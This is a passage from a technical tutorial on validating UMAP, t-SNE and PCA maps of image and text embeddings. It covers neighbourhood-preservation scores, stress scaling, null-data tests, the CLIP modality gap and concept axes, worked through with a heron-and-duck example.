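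UMAP can create outliers, so they need their own check. In maps of language models' internal states, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found that fitting UMAP on 500,000 points nearly always produced extreme outliers, which squeezed most of the data into a small cluster. Fitting it on 100,000 points often produced none, although both maps displayed 500,000 points. A photograph far from the others on a map isn't an outlier if its distance to its tenth nearest neighbour in the embedding is no greater than the collection's median.

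If a single heron appears among ducks, step 1 can confirm that its nearest neighbours are ducks, but not that the model is wrong. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) points out that when an item's label differs from the majority label of its neighbours, the mismatch doesn't show which is correct, and that both may be valid if the item is ambiguous.

### Step 2: score the map

Trustworthiness and continuity compare each item's k nearest neighbours on the map with its k nearest in the original space. A false neighbour is one that appears only on the map, and a missing neighbour is one that the map has moved away. For n items, the formulas in *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) amount to

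trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (original rank − k), summed over all false neighbours

continuity = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ (map rank − k), summed over all missing neighbours

The rank is 1 for the nearest item, 2 for the next, and so on, so a false neighbour from far away adds a larger penalty than one that was just outside the k nearest.

Take three herons (A, B, C) and three ducks (D, E, F) whose embeddings lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 10, 12 and 15. The map keeps these positions except that it puts heron C at 13, among the ducks. With k = 2:

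| Item | Nearest two originally | Nearest two on the map | False neighbours (original rank) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, D | D (3) | 1 |
| B | A, C | A, D | D (3) | 1 |
| C | B, A | E, F | E (4), F (5) | 5 |
| D | E, F | E, C | C (3) | 1 |
| E | D, F | C, D | C (3) | 1 |
| F | E, D | C, E | C (3) | 1 |

The penalties add up to 10. This sum is multiplied by 2/(6 × 2 × 5), or 1/30, so trustworthiness is 1 − 10/30 = 0.67. The penalties for missing neighbours add up to 12, so continuity is 1 − 12/30 = 0.60.

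These scores look better than they are, because a random layout scores about one half. The factor in front scales the penalty by its largest possible value, which occurs when every item's neighbours on the map are the k items farthest from it originally. Only a map that is systematically wrong can score 0. A random layout draws neighbours equally from all ranks, so their average rank is in the middle and the penalty is about half the maximum. The exact average for trustworthiness is

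1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / [(n − 1)(2n − 3k − 1)]

which is 0.52 for the six birds and 0.50 for 10,000 photographs with k = 10. A score of 0.75 is therefore only halfway between random and perfect.

A map of a large collection can also have very high trustworthiness when its neighbourhoods are poor. Suppose that on a map of 10,000 photographs, all ten neighbours of every photograph are false, and their average neighbour rank in the original embedding is 200. Trustworthiness is still 0.98, because rank 200 is near the top of 10,000. It helps to also report the share of original neighbours that the map keeps, which is zero here.

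A score for the whole map can't show whether one island is real, so the analyst should average the scores over the herons alone. (Maps of images with text also need separate scores for each kind of item.) If the herons' trustworthiness is near one half, the map is no evidence that they belong together. If their continuity is well below that of the other birds, the map may have separated them from true neighbours, and the analyst should disregard the gap. High scores don't confirm a gap, because they depend only on the rank order of distances, not their size.

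### Why stress depends on the size of the map

Many evaluations also report stress, which compares distances instead of ranks. The usual version, normalized stress, is

√[ Σ(D − d)² / ΣD² ]

where D is the original distance between two items and d is their distance on the map. Despite its name, it changes when someone enlarges or shrinks the map. Suppose three items have original distances of 1, 2 and 3, and a perfect map drawn at double size has distances of 2, 4 and 6. Its normalized stress is 1, the same as for a map with all three items on one spot.

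Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, tested how the size of a map affects its stress on 24 datasets. At the default sizes, a random layout never had lower stress than MDS. When they made all the maps ten times larger, the random layout beat MDS in 79.6 per cent of trials. MDS chooses its scale to match the original distances, so enlarging its map makes the match worse. The random points started in a small square, so enlarging their layout can bring their distances closer to the original ones.

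Their remedy is to multiply all the map distances by whatever factor α gives the lowest stress before computing it:

α = ΣDd / Σd²

For the doubled map, α is 28/56 = 0.5 and the stress falls to 0, as it should. (The paper prints ΣD² as the denominator, which would give 2 here and enlarge the map again.)

When Smelser and colleagues used this correction to rescore maps by five methods from an earlier survey, the ranking of the methods changed on all 16 datasets. Under normalized stress, t-SNE ranked last on 80 per cent of the datasets, but under the corrected version it ranked second on 80 per cent. UMAP never ranked above t-SNE under the corrected version, contrary to a common belief that UMAP preserves long distances better. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimizes also depends on scale. Trustworthiness, continuity and the silhouette score don't, because resizing a map changes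 neither ranks nor ratios of distances.

### Step 3: repeat the projection

UMAP and t-SNE both involve chance, so the analyst should rerun them with other random seeds and a few other settings. The analyst can save the list of photographs in the island and check, on each new map, how many of their neighbours are also on the list. Comparing positions would be too strict because a whole island can move without changing its members. If the heron photographs scatter in most runs, the analyst should drop the cluster.

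Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, studied this variation and released more than a million projections of well-known datasets. For their first analysis, they ran UMAP at its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each, and measured the Procrustes distance between runs (the difference that remains after aligning two maps as closely as possible). This distance varied greatly between datasets. On 200 points from a set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts using identical settings could disagree about how many clusters the data contain.

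Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real either. Nylund and colleagues mapped points from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, which has no clusters. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, yet all of them showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have. Any finite sample has accidental clumps, and since every run starts from the same sample, every run can reproduce them. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, found UMAP much more stable than t-SNE when run on subsamples of a dataset, but that stability doesn't show that its maps are accurate.

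Nylund and colleagues therefore change the data slightly before each run, by adding random noise or leaving out some items. They then align the maps and place each item at its median position, because an average could put an item that alternates between two clusters in the empty space between them. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the false structure with little effect on the maps' quality scores. Larger changes damaged neighbourhoods, though they often improved the overall layout. A cluster that disappears after 1 per cent noise is too fragile to support a conclusion about the model.

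The variation can also appear on the map itself. Nylund and colleagues propose five displays, one of which draws an ellipse around each item to show where it landed across the runs. Another shows a selection of the maps side by side, chosen at even intervals from the most to the least different from a reference map. This side-by-side display makes changes in the clusters easier to see but individual items harder to follow. They haven't yet compared how well people interpret the five displays.

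Testing a single item's position takes less computation than rerunning the whole map. *GhostUMAP* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2024) adds copies of items, called ghosts, to one UMAP run. The other points attract and repel the ghosts, but the ghosts don't affect the other points, so the map stays the same. *GhostUMAP2* (2025), by the same researchers, uses ghosts to test the effects of the starting positions and of the random sampling of items to repel. It reports that chance often determines an item's position more than its neighbours do. If a heron appears among the ducks but its ghosts are scattered across the map, its position isn't evidence that its embedding is close to theirs.

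Comparing projection methods helps if they fail in different ways. t-SNE and UMAP both build the map from nearest neighbours and exaggerate gaps, so their agreement adds little. PCA never lengthens distances, so a gap that also appears on a PCA map is much stronger evidence of a gap in the embedding, though one may still exist if PCA doesn't show it.

### Step 4: project data without structure

The last check is to run the same procedure on data of the same size that contain no clusters. One way to make such data is to draw 600 random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, then scale them to length 1. Shuffling each coordinate among the photographs is easier but less strict, because it destroys the correlations between coordinates, and the real data could look more structured for that reason alone.

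Next, the analyst projects the random vectors with the original map's settings, picks out the clearest cluster with the same clustering program, and computes its silhouette score in the original space. The analyst does this for 19 random datasets and for the real data. If the real data had no more structure than the random datasets, its cluster would score highest only about one time in 20. If several random datasets score as high, the analyst drops the cluster. Unlike shuffling the labels in step 1, this comparison accounts for someone having picked the cluster because it looked good.

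The comparison should use measured scores, because random data can show convincing patterns on a map. UMAP split Irizarry's 100 random points into groups, and the false dense areas in the map by Nylund and colleagues persisted across 1,000 runs.

A pattern that passes this test reflects some structure in the embedding, but that structure may be weak. The almost equidistant cells that Bergam and colleagues constructed could form clear islands on a map, score well on trustworthiness, look the same in every run and differ clearly from noise. Only the distances or cosines from step 1 would show how weak the separation is.

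### Classes are not clusters

People often judge a map by how well it separates labelled classes. *MAPLE*, for example, reports a neighborhood hit of 0.922 on its map of a set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.911 for UMAP. Judging a map this way makes sense only if the classes are also separate in the original space. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) points out that one class can form several clusters, and several classes can form one. *MAPLE* reduces the risk by using datasets with well-defined classes, but someone looking for mismatches can't assume the classes are separate, because they are trying to find out whether the model separates them.

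If the model's embeddings mix herons with egrets, a map that separates them is less faithful than one that mixes them, even though it looks better and has a higher silhouette score. The separated map would also hide the mismatch the birdwatcher is looking for.

Jeon, Kuo and colleagues propose scoring the difference between how well classes separate in the original space and on the map. Label-Trustworthiness falls when classes overlap more on the map than in the original space, and Label-Continuity falls when they overlap less. For example, if the separation between herons and egrets, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 in the original space and 0.9 on the map, Label-Continuity falls. In their experiments, the two scores were more accurate than ordinary trustworthiness and continuity at measuring how well a map preserves cluster structure.

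These scores can mislead when classes surround one another. Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026), in *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, tested five nested spheres, each a separate class. The label scores rely on class centres, which all coincide in this case, so they counted the classes as overlapping and ranked a random layout best. The silhouette score was highest for a UMAP map that turned each sphere into a separate blob, which lost the nesting.

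Their alternative measures the angle between two items in one class, as seen from an item in another class, and compares the cosine of that angle in the original space with its cosine on the map. The index is the average squared difference between the two cosines, so lower is better. On the nested spheres, the best-scoring map came from a method that directly minimizes this index, so the result is weak evidence that the index works better in general.

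### When an expected cluster does not appear

Sometimes the herons don't form a cluster on the map. The model may not group them, the neighbour setting may be wrong, or the layout may have failed. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these causes by examining the graph of weighted links between neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before placing any points.

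For each item, precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to items of its own class. A heron linked to two herons with weights 1 and 0.6, and to a duck with weight 0.4, has a precision of 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. Recall measures how well the item connects to the rest of its class:

recall = L / [L + αM + (1 − α)U]

L is the number of other herons the photograph links to, M is the number it doesn't link to directly, and U is the number it can't reach even through a chain of herons. The user chooses α between 0 and 1, and a higher α requires a denser cluster. If the photograph links to two of 11 other herons and can't reach three of them, its recall is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40 at α = 0 and 2/(2 + 9) = 0.18 at α = 1.

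Low precision means the graph mixes herons with other birds, so a good layout will mix them too. High precision with low recall means herons link to each other but form disconnected groups, and using more neighbours may join them. If precision and recall are both high and the map still splits the herons, the layout caused the split.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues found a clear layout error in a UMAP map of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain. The members of one class of fibres were all connected, as the class's very high recall showed, but another class appeared to cut it in two on the map. A second run with the same settings showed the class in one piece.

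In another case, the expected number of clusters was wrong. A dataset of human activities had six labelled classes, but the link weights suggested only about three groups. For one class, 97 per cent of the link weight was within the class, while the other five formed one group of two and one of three. When the researchers used a standard method to divide the original data into three clusters and used these as the labels, precision rose considerably. There was little sign that the data had ever contained six clusters, so the model of the data had not lost three of them.

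Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use precision and recall to choose the neighbour setting, searching for the value that best connects the labelled classes. If even that setting leaves herons mixed with ducks, the embedding probably mixes them too. But a map drawn with that setting isn't evidence that herons form a cluster, because the search used the labels. The best setting can also differ between classes. For the nerve fibres, the search gave a perplexity of 606 overall, but one class needed 1,331 to become fully connected, and at that value other classes moved closer together.

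### Showing errors on the map

A map can display some of these checks. The simplest way is to colour every point by its trustworthiness or continuity, so the viewer can see which regions are unreliable. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) is a tool that adds information from inside t-SNE.

t-viSNE colours each point by the density of its original neighbourhood, which it gets from the width σ that t-SNE chose for the item. In a test with three groups of different densities, t-SNE drew them at about the same size, and the colours restored the difference. The size of each point shows how much disagreement remains between its neighbour probabilities in the original space and on the map. In a well-known set of iris flowers, the largest points lay where two species meet. Small points don't confirm a gap, though, because t-SNE can match its probabilities perfectly and still exaggerate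 the distance between groups.

When the user selects a cluster, t-viSNE compares how well the map preserves neighbourhoods in that cluster and across the whole map, for a range of neighbourhood sizes (k). Another panel plots the distance between each pair of points in the original space against their distance on the map. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues left the problem of clusters appearing in random data to future work, so t-viSNE doesn't replace step 4.

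Some items have no single correct position on a 2D map because they belong in two places. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) presents a program that shows such an item more than once. The program removes redundant links from UMAP's neighbour graph, then looks for items that connect otherwise separate neighbourhoods. If removing an item splits the graph within two links of it into separate parts, the program replaces the item with one copy for each sufficiently connected part. It then draws the map. Selecting a copy shows dashed lines to the others.

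They tried this on the embeddings of a network trained to recognise house numbers. The network had misclassified a "1" as a "7", and the ordinary UMAP map placed the image only among the sevens. An analyst would have concluded that its embedding was not similar to those of the ones. The new map also placed a copy of the image among the ones. An analyst couldn't have found the problem from trustworthiness and continuity scores, because ambiguous items had high, middling and low scores on both.

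In a set of handwritten digits, the program placed one "8" among both the eights and the ones. A person would probably not find it similar to a "1", but the two were close by the program's similarity measure, which compared pixels. A split item like this can reveal a mismatch between the representation and the viewer's concept. The absence of split items is only weak evidence that the two match, since the result depends on the neighbour setting and on how many links the program removes. The method also misses groups of ambiguous items. For example, several photographs that all lie between herons and egrets form a neighbourhood of their own rather than being split.

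## Putting images and text on one map

The birdwatcher might add the words "heron", "egret" and "duck" to the map of photographs to see which birds the model places nearest to each word. With CLIP and most similar models, an ordinary projection puts all the photographs in one cluster and all the words in another. This happens because of the modality gap (a modality is a kind of data, such as images or text).

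### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named the gap and defined it as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, with every embedding scaled to length 1:

gap = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

The size of the gap is the length of this vector, which is 0 if the two averages coincide and can't exceed 2. The gap was 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

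Another measure is how accurately a linear classifier can tell image embeddings from text embeddings. The two measures can give different results because two groups can have the same average but different shapes. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted each modality's average from its embeddings. The image and text distributions still differed detectably in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

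Newer models have a gap too. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured it on COCO in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They also measured how often an item's true partner was its best match among 256 candidates.

| Model | Gap | Partner ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.82 | 71% |
| CLIP, large | 0.81 | 74% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.72 | 77% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 0.75 | 81% |
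| SigLIP | 1.04 | 81% |
| SigLIP2 | 1.05 | 81% |

The two SigLIP models, from Google, have the largest gaps but match pairs better than CLIP does, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model links images to text. CLIP's gap also varied with the data, from 0.72 on a collection of web images to 0.86 on ImageNet, so a comparison between models needs to use the same items for both.

Some recent embedding models are adapted from multimodal language models, which pass images and text through one shared network. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) tested several of these on video clips and their captions. A prompt asking for a one-word summary of the input greatly reduced the gap between video and text embeddings in LLaVA-NeXT, but Qwen2VL, Qwen3VL, InternVL3 and Tarsier still had a substantial gap with the same prompt. A gap can therefore occur even without two separate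 encoders. Fine-tuning on text alone reduced it in these four models.

### Why retrieval works and the map still shows two islands

Take two photographs and two words with these embeddings, all of length 1:

- heron photograph: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- duck photograph: (0, 0.8, 0.6)
- "heron": (0.8, 0, −0.6)
- "duck": (0, 0.8, −0.6)

The first two numbers describe the bird and the third only the modality. The averages for the two modalities are (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4, −0.6), so the gap between them is 1.2. The heron photograph has cosine 0.28 with the word "heron" and −0.36 with "duck", so a search among the words finds the right one. But its cosine with the duck photograph is 0.36, so its nearest neighbour overall is the duck photograph.

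In a large collection, nearly all of an item's nearest neighbours can belong to its own modality. Sharma and Saxena put images and captions in a single search index and counted a result as correct only if it was a matching item from the other modality. The average score was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, where scores are higher when correct results appear near the top of the first ten.

t-SNE and UMAP build their maps from nearest neighbours, so almost nothing links the images to the text and the two drift apart. PCA separates them for a different reason. Sharma and Saxena found that the direction in which the combined embeddings vary most contained between 94.4 and 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the two averages. The first axis of a PCA map therefore mainly separates images from text, which leaves one axis for everything else.

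A collection with a narrow subject forms tighter clusters. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, report how concentrated the embeddings are in eight datasets. Their figures imply an average cosine of about 0.94 between CLIP's embeddings of chest X-rays, compared with 0.48 for photographs of everyday scenes. A collection of only bird photographs would probably fall between the two.

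### Misjudging the gap from a UMAP map

It is tempting to judge the gap by looking at the islands. Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *ViCLIP-OT*, trained several models on Vietnamese captions, using the same encoders with different losses. One model used CLIP's loss and another used SigLIP's, which scores each image-text pair separately. ViCLIP-OT adds a term to CLIP's loss that matches images to text across the whole batch, and ViSigLIP-OT adds the same term to SigLIP's. On the UMAP maps, the SigLIP model's images and text form two separate clusters, while the CLIP model's are well mixed. Tran and colleagues write that CLIP shows "no apparent modality gap". Their own measurements show that it has one:

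| Model | Gap | Average cosine of true pairs | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP loss | 0.195 | 0.52 | 61.6% |
| ViCLIP-OT | 0.103 | 0.66 | 67.3% |
| SigLIP loss | 0.584 | 0.36 | 64.8% |
| ViSigLIP-OT | 0.318 | 0.39 | 69.0% |

The CLIP model's gap is nearly twice that of ViCLIP-OT. The SigLIP model, even though its map shows two islands, beats the CLIP model at retrieval by about three points, and ViSigLIP-OT has the best recall of the four models despite having the second-largest gap.

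The mixed map also misleads about individual pairs. An average cosine of 0.52 means that a photograph and its caption are typically about 0.98 apart, five times the distance between the image and text averages. UMAP mixes the modalities once enough neighbour links cross between them, which can happen while matching images and captions are still far apart. When hardly any links cross, it draws two separate clusters whether the gap is moderate or very large. The distance between the averages takes one line of code to compute and belongs in the caption of any map that shows both modalities.

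### Where the gap comes from

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to how the encoders are initialized. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialized ResNet, a common image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. When Liang and colleagues initialized a model 25 times and embedded the same data each time, each version produced a separate cone. The embeddings from two encoders therefore occupy separate regions before training, even if both encoders receive the same data.

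Training may not close this initial gap, even though the contrastive loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* The loss pulls each caption towards its own image and pushes it away from all the images, most strongly from the closest ones. In the example above, every photograph is 1.2 away from every word along the third coordinate. The pull on "heron" in that direction is 1.2, and if the weights of the pushes add up to 1, the pushes also total 1.2. The pull and the pushes cancel, so training aligns the first two coordinates and leaves the third unchanged.

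Chowers and colleagues prove that training moves two tight, well-separated clusters towards this state, because it first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap. In 50 random initializations of CLIP, the clusters were tight compared with the distance between them. The condition on the weights approximately held late in training, but not early on.

Other researchers argue that the loss can create a gap by itself. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the other suspected causes in a simulation, still found a gap at the end of training, and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap". In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) gave two encoders the same architecture and starting weights, then trained them on differently altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders'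 average outputs moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always tell which encoder an output came from. At 0.09, the averages were only 0.07 apart, and at higher temperatures the classifier did no better than chance. CLIP's temperature falls to 0.01 during training.

This happens because a low temperature heavily penalizes wrong rankings. Suppose a photograph has similarity 0.5 to its own caption and 0.6 to a wrong one. With only these two captions, the loss is 1.3 at a temperature of 0.1 but 10 at 0.01. If the model can't correct the order, it can still reduce the loss by making the similarities almost equal. At 0.55 and 0.56, the loss at the lower temperature falls from 10 to 1.3, although the ranking is still wrong. Captions that are all about equally similar to a photograph form a tight cluster at some distance from it, which produces the gap.

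A third explanation is that images and captions contain different information. A photograph shows the light, the reeds and the angle of the bird's neck, while the caption may only say "heron by a lake". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists this imbalance in the training data among competing explanations. Dhimoïla and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split embeddings into features, and found that the features active in only one modality accounted for the gap. Removing those features closed the gap without harming performance. This result shows what the gap consists of in a trained model, but doesn't explain why training produced it.

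In the digits experiment, a contrastive loss at low temperature was enough to produce a gap. Both encoders began with the same weights and received the same kind of image, which shows that neither separate starting cones nor unequal information is necessary. But the experiment used a very small network, and CLIP was trained with all three conditions present, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed to CLIP's gap.

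### Closing the gap by shifting the averages

The simplest way to remove the gap from a finished model is to move the image and text embeddings towards each other by the difference between their averages, then scale each embedding back to length 1. Changing the gap has had mixed effects on accuracy. Liang and colleagues found that enlarging CLIP's gap could improve classification on some datasets. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that closing it significantly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

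Sharma and Saxena explain much of the conflict by comparing four operations that researchers all call "removing the gap". The table gives the average changes for CLIP and SigLIP models, in points out of 100. "The main direction" contains most of the difference between the averages.

| Operation | Zero-shot classification | Retrieval between images and text | Search in a mixed index |
|---|---|---|---|
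| Subtract the average position along the main direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Delete the main direction | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Delete it, then rescale to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Subtract each modality's whole average, then rescale | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

All four helped in the mixed index, where the gap had kept images and text apart. The losses elsewhere arise because texts differ slightly in their positions along the main direction. If a photograph is at 0.60 on this direction, "heron" at −0.60 and "duck" at −0.55, the direction contributes −0.36 to the photograph's similarity with "heron" and −0.33 to its similarity with "duck". Moving the photograph to 0 removes both contributions, so "heron" gains 0.03 on "duck", enough to change many close decisions. In the experiment, subtracting the offset from the images changed 27 per cent of the predictions, more often for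 the worse than for the better.

Chowers and colleagues avoid this by removing from the gap vector any part that lies along the differences between texts. Shifting the texts by what remains changes every text's squared distance to a given photograph by the same amount, so the texts stay in the same order of distance from it. In their experiments, accuracy stayed the same, and predictions changed less when noise or rounding altered the embeddings.

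Restrepo and colleagues closed the gap between image and text embeddings in ten steps and trained a linear classifier on each image's embedding joined to its text's embedding. Partly closing the gap improved results on medical and everyday datasets, but closing it completely sometimes made results slightly worse, particularly for medical models on retinal photographs. A linear classifier with an intercept can undo a constant shift, so these changes probably come from rescaling the embeddings to length 1 or from easier training, rather than from the smaller gap itself.

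The gap can also be reduced during training. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a modified loss that swaps the image and text embeddings in 1 per cent of the pairs, so that some images are compared with other images. This gave a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.88 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the right caption still came first for 76 per cent of the images. Raising the temperature to 0.7 reduced the gap further, to 0.02, but the right caption came first for only 50 per cent of the images. These results suggest that caption matching depends more on how the gap is closed than on how small it becomes.

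Subtracting each modality's average embedding is a quick way to bring photographs and words together on a map, but it also changes the similarities within each modality. In Sharma and Saxena's mixed index, the new order of same-modality items had a correlation of only 0.80 with the old one. It is best to shift a copy of the embeddings for the map and compute all neighbours and cosines from the originals.

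### Modal Fusion Map, step by step

Modal Fusion Map, the projection method in *ModalChorus*, leaves the embeddings unchanged and instead adjusts the distances that the map tries to reproduce.

1. **Joint distance matrix.** The program computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between all pairs of items and arranges the results in blocks: image to image, text to text, and image to text. It divides each block by its own mean. In the four-item example, the two photographs are 0.64 apart, as are the two words. The heron photograph is 0.72 from "heron" and 1.36 from "duck", and the mean of the image-text block is 1.04. After the division (ignoring the zero distances from items to themselves), the photographs are 1 apart, and the heron photograph is 0.69 from "heron" and 1.31 from "duck".

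2. **Network.** A three-layer neural network takes each embedding of 512 or 1,024 numbers and outputs two map coordinates. Training adjusts the network, not the individual points.

3. **Correlation loss.** The program computes the correlation between the distances in the matrix and those on the map, and training pushes it as high as possible. Enlarging the map doesn't change a correlation, so this loss avoids the problem of scale that affects normalized stress. The program computes one correlation for all the distances, with a weight of 10, and another for the image-text distances alone, with a weight of 2.

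4. **Rank-order loss.** For each text and each pair of images, the program checks whether the image that is closer to the text in the matrix is also closer on the map. Suppose a draft map puts "heron" 2.0 from the heron photograph and 1.5 from the duck. The product (0.69 − 1.31) × (2.0 − 1.5) is −0.31, and its negative sign shows that the order is wrong, so the program adds a penalty of 0.31. A correct order gives a positive product and no penalty. The program divides the total by the overall size of the image-text distances on the map, so that shrinking the map doesn't help, and gives it a weight of 0.05.

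Data Context Map, which Cheng and Mueller introduced in 2015, also starts from a joint matrix. They designed it to show a table's rows and columns together, such as cars with their price and weight, and set the distance between a row and a column to 1 minus the row's value in that column. To use it for embeddings, *ModalChorus* replaces that distance with the cosine distance between image and text. Data Context Map then applies MDS to the whole matrix. It treats every distance alike and has no separate term for the order of images around a text, although retrieval depends on that order. In the examples in *ModalChorus*, it spread images fairly evenly around the words, where Modal Fusion Map showed a dense cluster of similar pictures.

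### What the scores mean

*ModalChorus* ran 500 test rounds. Each round projected 500 random COCO images together with the names of COCO's 80 object categories, and computed trustworthiness and continuity with k = 30. The scores compare neighbours across the two modalities (inter-modal) and within a single modality (intra-modal).

| Method | Inter-modal trustworthiness | Inter-modal continuity | Intra-modal trustworthiness | Intra-modal continuity |
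|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.918 | 0.930 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| MDS | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.854 |
| t-SNE | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| Data Context Map | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.894 |
| Modal Fusion Map | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.876 | 0.912 |

The differences are easier to judge as ranks. If a word's 30 neighbours come from the 500 images, Modal Fusion Map's inter-modal trustworthiness of 0.959 means that the average neighbour on the map is about 19 places outside the true top 30, counting true neighbours as 0. The average is 28 places for Data Context Map and 32 for t-SNE. Modal Fusion Map is therefore better at showing which images are closest to a word, but it still places some false neighbours around words. Among the images themselves, the same calculation gives 56 places for Modal Fusion Map and 41 for t-SNE, so t-SNE is better for finding similar photographs.

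The random selection of images is unlikely to explain these gaps after 500 rounds, but the gaps come from one dataset, and Modal Fusion Map's rank-order loss directly rewards part of what the inter-modal scores measure. Rank order alone is evidently not enough to arrange the images, since a variant of the joint-matrix approach that used only rank order had an intra-modal trustworthiness of 0.530, hardly better than the 0.51 expected from a random layout.

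The inter-modal scores also make t-SNE look more useful than it is for this purpose. They rank images only against other images, so a map can score 0.929 even if all the words are clustered far from the images. If that cluster is 10 cm away and the distances to the nearest and farthest images differ by only a few millimetres, the order may be right but nobody can see it. *ModalChorus* makes the same point about t-SNE and MDS.

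### What a fused map hides

Dividing each block by its mean makes the average image-text distance 1, whatever it was before. A fused map therefore can't show the size of the modality gap, and it can reverse the order of an item's neighbours. In the four-item example, the heron photograph was closer to the duck photograph (0.64) than to the word "heron" (0.72). After the division, it is closer to the word (0.69) than to the duck photograph (1). Even a map that reproduced the adjusted distances perfectly would place "heron" beside its photograph, although their cosine is only 0.28.

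This is useful for comparing words. If "heron" is closer than "duck" to a group of photographs, the model probably ranks the words that way too. But a short distance on the map isn't evidence that the word describes the photographs well. *ModalChorus* warns against drawing a prompt at the centre of the images generated from it when their embeddings are far from the prompt's, because users may conclude that the model has matched the two fully.

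When a word appears among some photographs on the map, the birdwatcher can check the match with cosines from the original embeddings. They can compare the word's cosines with those photographs to rival words' cosines with the same photographs, and to the word's own cosines with photographs of other birds. If "heron" has an average cosine of 0.27 with the heron photographs and 0.26 with the ducks, the model links the word to herons only slightly more strongly than to ducks, even if the map draws it right beside the herons. Cosines between two photographs aren't a useful comparison, because the gap between image and text embeddings raises them relative to cosines between a photograph and a word.

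## Ordering items along a concept axis

A concept axis places each photograph on a line according to one number, such as how much more similar the model rates it to "heron" than to "duck". This number comes from the cosines between the words and the photograph in the original embedding space, so no map is needed. The positions don't depend on a random start or a neighbour setting, and adding photographs doesn't move the existing ones unless someone rescales the axis.

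A map may not show the distinction of interest. In *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings* (2017), Liu, Bremer and colleagues made a PCA map of singular and plural nouns. The map separated kinds of things, such as animals and fruits, because these differ more than singulars and plurals do. An axis fitted to the labels "singular" and "plural" separated the two forms. But a badly chosen axis also gives each item an exact position, even though it measures the wrong concept.

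### Three formulas

The simplest axis uses one text. If x is the embedding of a photograph and t the embedding of the text, both of length 1, then

position = x · t

which is their cosine. The second formula compares two texts, A and B:

position = x · A − x · B = x · (A − B)

The previous section used a heron photograph at (0.8, 0, 0.6), a duck photograph at (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the words "heron" at (0.8, 0, −0.6) and "duck" at (0, 0.8, −0.6). This section adds a photograph of both birds at (0.57, 0.57, 0.6) and a photograph of a bicycle at (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), where the fourth coordinate is 0 for both words.

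| Photograph | Cosine with "heron" | Cosine with "duck" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.28 | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| Duck | −0.36 | 0.28 | −0.64 |
| Both birds | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Bicycle | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |

The modality gap contributes −0.36 to every cosine in the table. The difference in the last column cancels the gap and anything else the two texts share. But it also gives the two birds and the bicycle the same value, so it helps to keep the separate cosines alongside.

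The third formula replaces the texts with two groups of examples. If the groups have average embeddings p and q, then

position = (x − m) · (p − q) / |p − q|, where m = (p + q)/2

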